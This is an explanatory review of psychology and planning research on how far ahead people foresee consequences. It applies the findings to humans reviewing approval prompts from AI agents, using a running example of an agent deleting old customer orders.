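# How well people foresee the consequences of delegated actions, and what this means for human review of autonomous systems

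## What must a person do to foresee the consequences of a delegated action?

A delegated action is an action that one party authorises and another carries out. For example, a manager authorises a payment that a bank then makes, or a ship's captain approves a course that the helmsman steers. Psychologists, and the human factors researchers who study how people work with machines, have long examined how well people can foresee the consequences of an action. The question now also applies to AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that pursue a task by taking actions with tools, such as running commands or using websites. Some agents stop before certain actions and show the user an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one specific action. The reviewer is the person who must approve, reject or stop the action, and therefore has to work out what approving it will lead to.

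Suppose a company asks an AI agent to free up storage. The agent finds that most of the rows in a table of customer orders are more than two years old, and it asks permission to delete them. The request describes the deletion accurately, the reviewer approves it, and the agent deletes the rows. That night a scheduled job rebuilds the sales summary from the orders table, so the summary now covers only the last two years. At the end of the month, the finance department runs a report comparing this year's sales with those of earlier years, and it fails because the summary no longer includes them. The failure is the third step after the approval, and the first two, the deletion and the rebuild, look harmless.

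### The parts of the task

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, set out what a planning problem contains, in a notation that AI researchers also use. There is a set of possible states of the world, a starting state, a set of actions, a function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a function U(s) for how good each state is. If a plan fixes one action for every state, the value of being in state s is

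V(s) = U(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over all the states that might come next. V appears on both sides. The value of the present state contains the value of the next one, which contains the value of the one after, so nobody can price the first step without following the chain to its end. For a reviewer the notation breaks down into five pieces of work.

| What the reviewer must do | In the database case |
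|---|---|
| Picture the present state | Know that the orders table feeds a nightly job and that the job feeds a report |
| Know how each action changes it | Know that the deletion is permanent and that the job rebuilds the summary from scratch |
| Chain the changes together | Carry the missing rows through the summary to the report |
| Judge the end state | Weigh a failed finance report against the storage saved |
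| Judge how likely it is | Estimate the chance that the report needs the older years and that nobody repairs the summary first |

A gap in any one row can lead to the same wrong approval. The first two rows concern what the reviewer knows, and careful thought does not make up for not knowing that a nightly job exists.

People plan from a simplified picture of a situation even when they have a complete one. Ho and colleagues give the example of someone rearranging a living room who considers what happens when they pull the coffee table but not what happens when they walk into the couch, and so backs into the couch while pulling the table. In their model, the value of a mental picture is the value of the plan it produces, minus a penalty for each cause-and-effect relation it includes. They tested this on 161 people, who each steered a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each and then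 rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. As the model predicted, people had noticed the obstacles that mattered for planning and passed over many of the rest. The model also predicted which obstacles people could later recall in further mazes, where some obstacles lay far from the best path but still mattered for choosing it.

These results are encouraging about how people simplify, but participants could see the whole maze on the screen, so the experiments measure how people select from what they can see. In the database case, the request doesn't mention the nightly job, so being good at selecting wouldn't help a reviewer notice it.

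Likelihood, the last row, is also easy to misjudge. If a reviewer thinks there is an even chance that the nightly job drops the old years, and an even chance that the report fails if it does, the chance of both is one in four. Two events together can never be more likely than either one alone. Yet in one of the three experiments in *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021), participants who predicted physical events rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. One possible explanation is Kahneman and Tversky's older proposal that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it, which is cited in *Toward the cognitive modeling of dynamic decision making*, an overview of models of how people decide in changing situations. If so, a reviewer who can vividly picture the broken report will overestimate the risk, and one who doesn't think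 of it will put the risk near zero.

### Running the chain in the mind

Psychologists call chaining the changes together mental simulation, which means imagining step by step what would happen if an action were taken. The clearest evidence of how people do this comes from studies of simple machines. *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* (Hegarty, 2004) reviews experiments in which people looked at a diagram of a rope running over several pulleys and said which way a given pulley would turn. People worked out the motion one part at a time, starting from the pull on the rope, even though all the parts move at once in the real device. They took longer to answer for the middle pulley than for the upper one, and longer still for the lower one. They looked at the pulley in question and the parts before it in the causal chain, but not at the parts after it.

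The Harvard Gazette (2025) describes experiments in which people tried to track moving balls that had vanished from view. They did much worse with two hidden balls than with two visible ones, and the researchers concluded that people imagine such objects moving largely one at a time. In *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics*, participants often reversed the order of events when they predicted a physical outcome.

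These findings concern objects in space. Applying them to databases is an analogy, and it may overstate how well a reviewer can foresee consequences. Hegarty also reports a study in which people judged how far they could tilt a wide and a narrow glass before the water ran out. They did badly when they relied on explicit knowledge, but were almost always correct when they closed their eyes and tilted an empty or imaginary glass. They had learned something from a lifetime of pouring that they could not put into words. Few people have similar experience with scheduled jobs and summary tables, so a reviewer there probably depends more on explicit knowledge and rules. Rules can be enough, as they were for people who solved a series of gear problems. They began by imagining each gear turning, noticed that neighbouring gears always turn in opposite directions, and used that rule from then on. An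 engineer who always checks what reads from a table before deleting from it has also switched from imagining the consequences to following a rule.

Simulation depends on working memory, the small store that holds and manipulates information during a task. Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its surroundings place on working memory and attention. Hegarty describes an experiment in which people reasoned about mechanical systems while remembering other material, and spatial material interfered more than verbal material. The British Psychological Society's *The value of a simple theory of working memory* sets out the psychologist Nelson Cowan's view that one overall limit applies whatever the format, so a designer can't assume that words and pictures have separate capacities that add together. Knowledge eases this limit, because an expert can hold as one chunk what a beginner has to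 hold as several separate ideas.

The limit matters less when a problem can be split into parts and worked through one at a time. *How many variables can humans process?* used problems in which people had to consider several interacting variables together. Accuracy and speed fell as the number of variables went from three to four, and with five variables, people did no better than chance. A simple chain of consequences is easier. Once the reviewer has worked out that the summary will lose its early years, they can stop thinking about the deleted rows. *Capacity Limits in Mechanical Reasoning* argues that splitting a task up in this way compensates for much of the limit. But the database case could easily be harder. The report might fail only if the job runs before finance exports its figures, the backup has expired, and it is a month when the report looks back more than two years. The reviewer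 would then have to consider five variables together: the deletion, the job, the export, the backup and the month. Gary Klein, in *Sources of Power*, a book on how experienced people decide in the field, likewise finds that mental simulation breaks down when a situation has too many parts that affect one another. In a passage quoted on Bookmate, he puts the limit at three moving parts and six steps, which is best read as a rule of thumb.

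### Why nobody can check everything

So far the reviewer has followed a single line of events. A decision tree contains every sequence of actions possible from a starting point, with their outcomes. *Approximate planning in spatial search* describes planning as a path through such a tree, from the root, which is the present state, to a leaf that meets the goal. With two options at each step, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sequences of three steps and 256 sequences of eight. Participants in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) had two options at each step and planned between two and eight choices ahead. The same paper gives the example of chess, where each player has thirty-odd moves to choose from. With thirty options at each step, there are 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 sequences of four steps, which would take 225 hours to consider at one second each.

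Because the request names one action, the reviewer avoids some of this problem, but not all of it. The agent will keep acting after the deletion, and if it has thirty options at each of its next three steps, it could follow 27,000 different sequences. The consequences also depend on whether the backup exists and whether anyone notices the short summary. To judge whether the deletion is the best way to free up storage, the reviewer would also have to foresee what would follow from the options the agent turned down.

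People cope by leaving most of the tree unexplored. Planning depth is the number of successive steps a person considers before choosing (in two-player games it is counted in plies, where one ply is one player's move), and pruning means dropping a branch without working out where it leads. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) describes a scheme in which the planner simulates to a limited depth and then uses habit to estimate the value of whatever lies beyond. A reviewer might stop simulating just before the step involving the nightly job and rely instead on the habitual judgment that deleting old data is usually fine. People also appear to adapt their planning depth to the problem (*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*).

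*Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* is a mathematical analysis of how to plan with limited effort. It finds that in large trees of possible actions, it is almost always best to sample one or two actions at each level and go as deep as possible. The result concerns idealised agents searching for the best course of action, and it applies loosely at best to someone looking for hidden harm. Still, it suggests that a reviewer with a minute to spare may learn more by following one likely consequence through many steps than by listing ten immediate ones.

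### When the plan is someone else's

The best-known field evidence on mental simulation comes from people who judged their own ideas. Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, reports on interviews with fire commanders about more than 30 difficult incidents, with 156 decision points. The commanders made over 80% of the decisions in less than a minute, and the situation changed an average of five times per incident. They said that they had not compared options, which surprised the researchers. Instead, they recognised the kind of fire in front of them, thought of the usual response, and imagined carrying it out in that building. They gave the order if the imagined response worked, repaired it if they found a flaw, and moved on to the next most typical response if they could not repair it. These are the commanders' own accounts, given afterwards, though later studies of other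 professions found much the same pattern.

An approval prompt changes nearly every condition that made this work. None of the studies described so far tested people on another party's plan, so I am inferring this from the differences between the two tasks. The commander's first idea came from years of fighting fires, and Klein (2008) stresses that the first option an experienced person thinks of is usually satisfactory. The agent's request does not come from the reviewer's experience, so the reviewer can't trust it for that reason. The commander also knew which responses he had passed over, whereas the reviewer may never learn that the agent could have compressed the old orders or moved them to cheaper storage.

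The commander could also see the fire directly, whereas the reviewer sees only the part of the state that the request describes. The request reflects the agent's understanding of the task, so if the agent has overlooked the finance report, the request will leave it out too. The reviewer is usually short of time, with a few lines of text to go on and other work waiting, while the agent may have read hundreds of files before it asked. The commander could repair a flawed idea, but a reviewer who can only choose "allow" or "refuse" can't reply "yes, but export the yearly totals first".

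Not having built the plan can also help a reviewer. Klein warns that people grow attached to a simulation they have built and explain away the evidence against it, losing track of how much they have explained away. A reviewer who did not build the plan has less to defend. The reviewer may also know things that the agent does not. In the database case, someone from finance would have spotted the problem immediately. The value of the review therefore depends heavily on who receives the prompt.

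### Recognition, projection and forecasting

People use "foreseeing the consequences" to describe at least three different abilities. One is recognition, which is knowing a bad action on sight. An engineer who sees a command to erase a company's entire live database refuses it without having to imagine what would happen next, because the danger is obvious from the command itself. Klein distinguishes this fast pattern matching from mental simulation, which is slow and deliberate. He argues that the fire commanders needed both, because pattern matching alone sometimes produces flawed options and deliberation alone would have let the fire get out of control.

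Projection is estimating the future state of a situation from its present state. In human factors, it is the third level of situation awareness, which is an operator's grasp of what is going on. The database case requires projection because deleting old records looks like ordinary housekeeping, so recognition would, if anything, lead a person to approve it.

Forecasting over months or years is another kind of task. A reviewer who wants to know whether a tax inspector will ask for the old orders next spring has no mechanism to step through, because the answer depends on people and events outside the system. The sensible starting point is how often inspectors have asked before. *A taxonomy of prospection* (Szpunar, Spreng and Schacter, 2014) makes a similar division, with four modes of thinking about the future. *Construction and Validation of an Anticipatory Thinking Assessment* illustrates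 them with a meeting: simulation is imagining what could happen there, prediction is judging whether it will go well, intention is the goal, and planning is the steps to prepare. An agent that asks for approval has already dealt with the goal and the steps, so the reviewer is left with simulation and prediction.

Someone can be good at one of these abilities and poor at another, and experiments seldom test more than one. If researchers plant an obviously destructive command among harmless ones and count the refusals, the catch rate (the share of harmful actions that a reviewer rejects) measures recognition. We could infer little from it about a case like the old orders. Planning experiments do measure projection, but in very small environments. *Naturalistic reinforcement learning* describes the usual task as planning a few steps ahead among a handful of states, with choices such as left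 or right. Even the longer sequences that Huys and colleagues used involved only six boxes on a screen and two buttons, with fixed rules about which button led where. The researchers more or less gave participants the first two rows of the table above and tested what they did with the rest.

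## How many steps ahead do people look, and what do they skip?

Researchers cannot directly observe how many steps ahead a person plans, so they estimate it from the person's choices. They write several planning programs that differ mainly in how many steps ahead they search, run them on the same problems the participants were given, and see which program best predicts the participants' choices. This method works only on problems where looking further ahead would change the choice.

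Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, show how such a planner works in four-in-a-row, a variant of noughts and crosses played on a board of four rows and nine columns. The planner scores a position by counting patterns that help towards a win. In their example, black's two candidate moves score 2.3 and 1.8, so a planner that looks one ply ahead plays the first. A planner that also considers white's replies to that move finds one that cuts its value to 0.3, which makes the second move look better. A person who plays the first move has chosen as the shallower planner would. Any one such choice could be luck, so researchers use thousands of them to estimate which depth fits best.

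Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to players of different skill. Kuperwajs and colleagues, who build on that work, report that it gave robust evidence that planning depth increases with expertise. A single figure for depth is a simplification, because the planner follows promising lines further than unpromising ones. It also overlooks some patterns at random, much as people do when their attention lapses.

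Estimates of how many steps ahead people look depend on how accurate the rest of the planning model is. To measure how predictable human moves are, Kuperwajs and colleagues trained neural networks on nearly 11 million games from a mobile app. The best network predicted 42% of moves correctly, which was better than the planning model and showed that the model was missing something about how people play. Someone who misses a threat one move away may not have looked ahead, or may have looked ahead and overlooked it. More time would help a reviewer with the first problem, but not necessarily with the second.

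### Experts at chess

The most often quoted figures come from chess, and *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans and colleagues, 2025) summarises them. In the classic studies, top players looked 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average and 6.8 to 9.1 at most. In another study, grandmasters averaged 13.8. It is unclear from the summary whether a move means one player's turn or a turn by each, which could change a figure by a factor of two.

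The choice of position probably explains much of the disagreement. Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić (2025), in *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, point out that the earliest work found no difference in depth between stronger and weaker players, most likely because it used a single, fairly simple position. Studies with other positions found that better players search deeper, and in one of them a grandmaster looked 40 plies ahead, 20 for each side. Experts search deeply when the position requires it, so an average taken over quiet positions will be low, however far ahead the player could look in a sharp one.

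Experts can look this far ahead partly because they don't work out every position from scratch. On one account that Campitelli and colleagues describe, a player imagines a move and recognises the resulting pattern of pieces, which brings the next move to mind. This knowledge is specific to chess. However, Campitelli and colleagues found that 25 strong players solved 98% of the problems in the Tower of London, a puzzle about moving balls between pegs, while 25 psychology students solved 72%. But people who plan well may be more likely to take up chess, and an earlier study that limited thinking time found no difference. An experienced reviewer's foresight may likewise depend on having seen similar systems before.

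### Beginners at new games

A reviewer who meets an unfamiliar system is more like a beginner than a grandmaster. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied beginners, with over 1,000 participants and 121 board games, almost all of them new to the players. The games were variations on noughts and crosses with different boards and rules. In some, the first player to get three in a row loses.

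In one experiment, 302 people each played several of these games once, against other first-time players. The model that best predicted their moves looks only one step ahead. It scores each empty square on the length of the line a piece there would make, the length of the opponent's line it would block, and how close the square is to the centre. Making a line of n pieces is worth 2ⁿ, so three in a row scores 2³ = 8. A block is normally scored as if the line were half a piece shorter, so stopping an opponent's three scores 2²·⁵, or about 5.7. The model then chooses a square at random, favouring those with higher scores.

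Over 9,892 moves, the one-step model predicted people's moves better than a version that searches about five steps deep, and better than random play. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, the one-step model gave the moves people made about 1.7 times the probability that the deeper model did, and about twice the probability under random play. In a mixture of the three models, the one-step model had more than half the weight for 243 of the 302 players. Near the end of a game, when few squares were left, deeper versions predicted moves about as well.

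Collins and colleagues also asked 238 people to estimate how likely the first player was to win, and how likely a draw was, in games they had never played. To model these judgements, the researchers had the one-step player play itself to the end several times and counted the results. The model best reproduced how much people's answers varied when it played about six games. So a person who looks one step ahead when choosing a move may still get a rough idea of how a whole game will end by imagining many such steps in sequence. People's judgements shared 62% of their variance with the correct answer in the 78 games for which the researchers could compute it.

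Six run-throughs will usually show what tends to happen, but they often miss rare outcomes. If an outcome has a 10% chance of occurring on each run, there is a 53% chance that it never appears in six independent runs. If it has a 5% chance, that rises to 74%.

### Matching depth to the problem

Participants in Eluchans and colleagues' own experiment planned much further ahead. They traced a path with a finger through a grid on their phones, collecting every "gem" without passing the same point twice, and had 60 seconds for each of 90 puzzles. Always heading for the nearest gem solves some puzzles. In others it leads to a dead end, and the solver has to plan for two to eight gems at once. The researchers compared the paths people took before their first correction with those of eight planning models, which planned for one to eight gems at a time. For each group of puzzles, the model that most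 often matched people's paths best was the one that planned just far enough ahead to solve them.

This is good evidence that planning depth is not fixed, though the sample may overstate how well people plan. The analysis covered only the 65 of 160 recruits who had tried at least 80 of the puzzles, and they may have been unusually persistent. Success fell as the required depth rose, and people's choices on the deeper puzzles looked more random.

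Even a short task can be longer than people plan for. Sass, Gönner and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, had 57 younger and 50 older adults steer a spaceship between planets to collect fuel, three moves at a time. Before making the first move, the younger adults had planned about 2.2 steps on average and the older adults about 1.5. The estimates from all these tasks use different units:

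| Task | Estimated planning depth | What counts as one step |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, top players in the classic studies | 3.6 to 5.4 on average, 6.8 to 9.1 at most | A move |
| Chess, grandmasters in another study | 13.8 on average | A move |
| New board games, first-time players | 1 | One player's move |
| Gem puzzles | 1 to 8, depending on the puzzle | Reaching one gem |
| Spaceship task, three moves long | 2.2 (younger adults), 1.5 (older adults) | One move of the ship |

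Differences in how steps are counted explain part of the gap between one step in the board games and eight in the puzzles, since reaching one gem can take several squares. The puzzles also have no opponent whose replies multiply the branches, and they show the whole grid on the screen, so people can see when they need to plan further ahead. Eluchans and colleagues do not know how people judged the depth they needed. They suggest that people either got a quick impression of the layout or started with a shallow plan and deepened it until it worked.

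Neither strategy would help much with an approval prompt. The request to delete the old customer orders looks like a one-step problem, and the obvious short plan (delete the rows, free the space) appears to work. Nothing reminds the reviewer to think ahead to the third step, where the finance report fails.

### Predicting someone else's move

In the experiments so far, people mostly chose their own actions. The study closest to reviewing is another by Collins and colleagues, in which 314 new participants watched videos of first-time players. Each video stopped at three points, and viewers distributed five clicks across the board to show where the player should move next. Across 249 board positions, the one-step model again matched people's answers most closely. The five-step model matched them less closely than random play did, partly because it favoured strong moves that beginners find counter-intuitive.

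People who watch therefore seem to look about as far ahead as people who play. The researchers measured how closely the models resembled the viewers. They don't report how often the viewers picked a good move, though they mention crowded boards on which people may have missed a winning or blocking move. The viewers' task also differed from a reviewer's, because they said what the player should do next, while a reviewer judges a specific action and needs to know what will follow from it.

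The counter-intuitive moves suggest that if an agent plans further ahead than its reviewer, some of its best requests will look odd, and a reviewer who looks one step ahead can't tell them apart from mistakes. Refusing every odd request would lose much of the benefit of the agent's planning, but a reviewer who got used to odd requests would let the mistakes through.

### Pruning at a large loss

Huys and colleagues found that people also leave whole branches of a decision tree unexplored because of a large loss. Their 46 volunteers first learned how two buttons moved them between six boxes on a screen. Each move then won or lost money, and the volunteers tried to get the highest total from a sequence of two to eight moves. The largest gain was 140 pence for everyone, while the largest loss was 140, 100 or 70 pence, depending on the group.

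One three-move route from the third box takes the large loss first, then loses 20 pence, then gains 140. In the group with the 140-pence loss, the total is −140 − 20 + 140 = −20 pence, the same as for a route that avoids the large loss. In the group with the 70-pence loss, the total is −70 − 20 + 140 = +50 pence, so taking the loss is clearly better.

People could accept the loss and collect the gain when the loss came at the start of a short sequence like this one. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move sequence, people tended to avoid the loss and so missed the gain that followed.

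Huys and colleagues tested several explanations by fitting models to the choices. A planner that evaluated every sequence to the end matched 77% of them. The best model matched 91%, and it assumed that people may stop evaluating a sequence after any move but are more likely to stop after a large loss. This held for 40 of the 46 participants. People weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but that was not enough to explain the extra stopping. The tendency was no weaker in the groups where it cost people money, which is why the researchers call it a reflex.

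For a reviewer, this reflex mostly leads to refusing good actions. Suppose an agent asks to take the ordering system offline for ten minutes to repair a fault that is corrupting orders. A reviewer who stops thinking at "offline" will refuse, and the corruption will continue. In the old-orders case, the harm follows steps that look harmless, so no early loss triggers the reflex. The reviewer misses that harm because of the general tendency to stop thinking after a few steps.

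Another result from the same experiment is closer to that case. One box usually led on to the 140-pence gain. With only one move left, people could no longer collect the gain, and moving to that box cost 20 pence while the other button paid 20. They still moved there about 40% of the time. The box's good record influenced them even when it no longer applied. A reviewer who has seen many clean-up requests end well could easily make the same mistake.

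### Ignoring unlikely branches

In the task that Sass and colleagues used, a "move" always took the ship to the next planet. A "jump" usually reached its target but could land on either of the target's neighbours, with a 5% chance of each in calm conditions and 25% in asteroid fields. Each step therefore has four possible results, one for a move and three for a jump, so a complete three-step plan has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 branches.

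The models that best fitted people's choices left out the less likely landings, which cuts the 64 branches to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. In the researchers' simulations, this shortcut matched the best possible score in calm conditions and earned 89% of it in asteroid fields, even though half of all jumps there missed their target. Younger and older adults both seemed to use the shortcut. Both groups also undervalued jumps because the result was uncertain, and older adults did so much more strongly.

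The shortcut works so well because every planet was worth a modest number of points, so an unlikely landing could not be much worse than a likely one. In real systems, it can be. If an action saves two hours of work but has a 5% chance of causing 200 hours of repairs, the expected repair time is ten hours, five times the time saved. A reviewer who ignores the unlikely branch sees only the two hours saved. A reviewer would most need to know whether people change their strategy when ignoring unlikely branches has worse consequences, which Sass and colleagues leave open.

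### Causes that people leave out

Someone who prunes a branch knew it was there and may return to it if asked. People can also leave a cause out of their picture of the situation, in which case they never consider the branch. Ho and colleagues found that people do this selectively, keeping the obstacles that matter for their route through a maze. The same pattern held when the obstacles disappeared before people started moving, so they had to plan the whole route in advance. The researchers leave open how people work out which obstacles to keep.

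Even a reviewer who knows every relevant cause may be unable to think about them together. *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford and colleagues, 2005) reports an experimental limit of about four interacting variables, though only for one kind of problem. Klein's limit of three moving parts over six steps, by contrast, is an estimate from fieldwork. Nobody varied the number of parts or steps to see when mental simulation failed, so a designer should not treat six steps as a safe length for a plan.

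### The case for looking only a short way ahead

Several of these researchers argue that shallow search is a sensible use of limited time and attention. Collins and colleagues' one-step player evaluates about 500 times fewer positions than the five-step version and runs about 700 times faster, yet its judgements of the games still correlate well with the correct answers. On this view, people who look one step ahead in a new game get most of the benefit of deeper search with much less effort.

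Sezener and colleagues turn the argument into a rule for when to stop planning. Before each step of planning, the planner estimates how much the step could improve its decision and compares this with the value of the time it would take. A step that can't change the decision has no value, however much the planner would learn from it. The rule also explains why people plan less deeply under time pressure.

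Suppose another minute of checking costs a company $1 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing a problem that would make the reviewer refuse. The minute is worth spending only if the problem would cost more than $1,000. For most routine requests it would cost less, so a reviewer who approves them after a quick look is behaving reasonably.

The weak point is the estimate of what lies beyond the last step considered, which in Sezener and colleagues' scheme comes from habit. They warn that habits are unreliable in changing environments. A reviewer who has approved 200 harmless deletions will expect the next one to be harmless too. If the next table is the first that feeds a nightly job, a reviewer following the rule will still stop looking, because the estimate of 1 in 1,000 came from very different tables.

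*Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* finds that, even with limited resources, it is usually best to search deeply along a few branches. But when good outcomes are rare and the planner can examine only a few possibilities, it does slightly better to spread them over many first steps. A reviewer searching for a harm may be closer to this exception if the harm is also rare. If so, it is less clear that the reviewer should spend a spare minute following one consequence as far as it goes.

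The experiments also give people quick, visible results, which reviewers often lack. A bad move may lose the game and a poor route leaves less fuel, so people can learn that they need to look further ahead. A reviewer may never hear that the finance report failed, or may not connect it with a request they approved weeks earlier. It may also be another department that has to deal with the problem, while the reviewer still saves the minute.

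Shallow planning works best when people can plan again later. A board-game player sees the opponent's reply before choosing again, and a pilot who lands on the wrong planet can plan a new route from there. People seem to value being able to change their plans. In the gem puzzles, they preferred points with many connections, which left more ways forward, even when those points were not on the shortest path. A reviewer has the same advantage if the agent asks before each action and every action can be undone. But the deletion of the old orders is permanent, so the reviewer can't restore them when the report fails at the end of the month.

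## What do time pressure, divided attention and fatigue do to foresight?

The participants in those experiments had only one task, whereas a reviewer may be near the end of a shift, with ten requests in a queue and a conversation open in another window. Time pressure mainly reduces how far ahead people look, while divided attention makes them rely more on whatever worked last time. The evidence on fatigue is harder to interpret, because later research has not supported some of the best-known findings.

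### Time pressure

Snider, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources*, tested planning on a moving decision tree. Players traced a path up through a triangular lattice of disks as it scrolled down a touchscreen, touching one disk in each row. Bigger disks earned more points. From any disk, players could reach only the two just above it, so every choice put part of the lattice out of reach, and taking a large disk could mean missing a larger one further up.

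The lattice scrolled at two speeds, one three times as fast as the other. The researchers estimated planning depth by comparing people's scores with those of simulated players that searched a fixed number of rows and replanned at fixed intervals. At the slow speed, people scored like a simulated player that looked four rows ahead and replanned after every step, or one that looked five rows ahead and replanned only every few steps. At the fast speed, the corresponding depths were two and three rows.

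A fixed budget of mental work would produce this trade-off. Snider and colleagues put the work at (d + 1) × 2ᵈ / r additions per step for a player who looks d rows ahead and replans every r steps. Looking two rows ahead and replanning at every step takes 3 × 4 = 12 additions per step, and looking three rows ahead and replanning every three steps takes about as many (4 × 8 / 3, or about 11). Reviewers face a similar choice between approving actions one at a time, looking a short way ahead, and studying a longer plan once and letting it run, at the risk that the situation changes in the meantime.

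Only six people took part, two of whom co-wrote the paper. The size of the drop also depends on how planning depth is estimated. When the researchers used only the moves that matched exactly one planning depth, the average depth was 3.3 rows at the slow speed and 2.8 at the fast one. Scores were only 3.8% higher at the slow speed, so the lost foresight did little harm in this game.

Snider and colleagues found no sign that hurried players saved effort by chasing the largest disks or avoiding the smallest. Players still weighed nearly everything within their horizon, but they didn't look as far ahead. Huys and colleagues found that people pruned instead, possibly because their volunteers had to remember what each move was worth, whereas the lattice displayed every value. An approval prompt rarely displays the consequences of an action, so a hurried reviewer may well prune too.

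Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, studied what people rely on when they stop working out every step of a plan. Thirty people went through three stages to reach one of four end points, only one of which held a reward at any time. Half had 2 seconds to respond at each stage and the other half had 0.7 seconds. Each choice led to its usual destination 70% of the time and to a different one 30%.

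A player's next choice after an unusual result shows how far ahead they planned. Suppose a player reaches the middle stage by the usual route, and an unusual result there takes them to the reward. A player who plans all the way to the end point will start differently next time, because the other route usually leads there. A player who plans one step and then goes by habit will head back to the same middle stage, because they remember that it turned out well.

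People given 0.7 seconds to choose showed less full planning than people given 2 seconds. After a win, they also showed more of a tendency to plan one step ahead and then rely on habit, but after a loss the groups did not detectably differ in this tendency. At the middle stage, with only one step left, habit had a weight of 0.59 in the 0.7-second group and 0.37 in the 2-second group. Neither group seemed to make the opening choice by habit alone, so even 0.7 seconds left time for one step of foresight.

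A reviewer usually has longer than a second or two to think. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes brain recordings in which people imagined successive states at about 800 milliseconds each. At that rate, a reviewer could imagine 75 steps in a minute, which is enough to follow several consequences a long way but far too few to cover the 27,000 sequences that the agent in the old-orders case could follow. Other recordings show much faster runs, at 40 to 200 milliseconds a step, and it is still unclear whether these serve a different purpose.

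### Strong players in fast chess

Researchers disagree about how much time pressure worsens chess players' moves. *Time Pressure, Skill, and Move Quality in Chess* (Calderwood, Klein and Crandall, 1988) compared a small number of masters and weaker club players in ordinary games and in blitz games, which allow only seconds per move. Move quality fell more in blitz for the weaker players than for the masters.

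In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) analyzed blitz tournaments in which each player had five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. The results still accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' ratings. Burns took this as evidence that differences in chess skill depend heavily on fast processes such as recognition.

That figure corresponds to a correlation of 0.9, which means that players finish in much the same order in fast and slow chess. The correlation doesn't measure how well they play. It would stay high even if everyone's moves became much worse in blitz, because the best players would still beat the rest. Five minutes also leaves time for some search, and people who search well slowly may search well quickly too.

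Moxley and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Intuition and Deliberative Thinking in Experts' Superior Tactical Decision-Making*, came closer to measuring what thinking time adds. They gave chess players problems with a clear best move and used a chess program to score each player's first preference and final choice. The final moves were better for both experts and weaker players, on easy and hard problems alike. These were tactical problems, where calculation helps most, while a real game also contains many quiet moves that a strong player can choose from general principles.

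The findings are consistent if a strong player's first idea is already good and further thought improves it. Under time pressure, the player would still have the first idea but not the improvement. Search takes longer the further ahead the consequences lie, because the player has to imagine each move and hold the resulting position in working memory. Recognition takes about as long whether the danger is two moves away or ten, because the player recalls what this kind of position tends to lead to, having learned it slowly years earlier.

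A hurried reviewer keeps this advantage only for patterns they have seen before. They may not have seen the link between a company's orders table and its finance report, because that link is specific to one system.

### Divided attention

Psychologists mostly measure what distraction does to planning with the two-step task, which separates choices based on a model of consequences from choices that repeat whatever paid off last time. The player first picks one of two pictures. Each picture leads to its own second pair 70% of the time and to the other picture's pair 30% of the time. The player then picks a picture from the pair that appears and either wins money or doesn't. The chances of winning drift slowly, so the player has to keep adjusting.

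Suppose a player picks the left picture, happens to land on the pair that usually follows the right one, and wins. Someone who repeats what paid off will pick left again. Someone who thinks about how the game works will pick right, because the right picture leads to the winning pair more often. The two strategies give the same answer after a usual transition and opposite answers after an unusual one:

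| What happened in the last round | Repeating what paid off | Using a model of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transition, win | Same first choice | Same first choice |
| Unusual transition, win | Same first choice | Switch |
| Usual transition, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual transition, no win | Switch | Same first choice |

Researchers call the strategy in the middle column model-free and the one on the right model-based. Most people do some of each, so the researchers estimate a weight w for each person:

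value of a choice = w × (model-based value) + (1 − w) × (model-free value)

A person with w = 1 plans every choice, and a person with w = 0 only repeats what paid off.

*The Curse of Planning* (Otto, Gershman and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which people played this game and, on some rounds, also did a second task that occupied working memory. On those rounds, they relied more on model-free choice. The balance shifted from round to round as the demands changed, so the same person could plan in one round and fall back on past rewards in another.

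Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, repeated the experiment with 22 people. On distracted rounds, two numbers in different print sizes appeared above the first pair of pictures. At the end of the round, the player had to say which side had shown either the number with the higher value or the one in larger print. Players didn't know in advance which question they would get, so they had to remember both answers while playing. On the first day, w was 0.12 lower on distracted rounds (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21).

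A shift of 0.12 in w can reverse a close choice. Suppose the structure of the game makes the left picture worth 0.52 and the right one 0.68, while past rewards alone suggest 0.70 and 0.50. The right picture has the higher combined value when w is 0.62, by 0.61 to 0.59, but the left picture leads by the same margin when w is 0.50.

Practice protected people from this. Another 23 people played the game for two days without distraction and were first distracted with the numbers on the third. Economides and colleagues detected no drop in w on their distracted rounds. But when distracted, they still gave less weight to the latest results and chose more erratically. Only the group that had practised with the numbers every day improved in both respects. By analogy, a reviewer who knows a system well may trace a consequence while answering messages, but still fail to take in that morning's notice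 that the backups have stopped.

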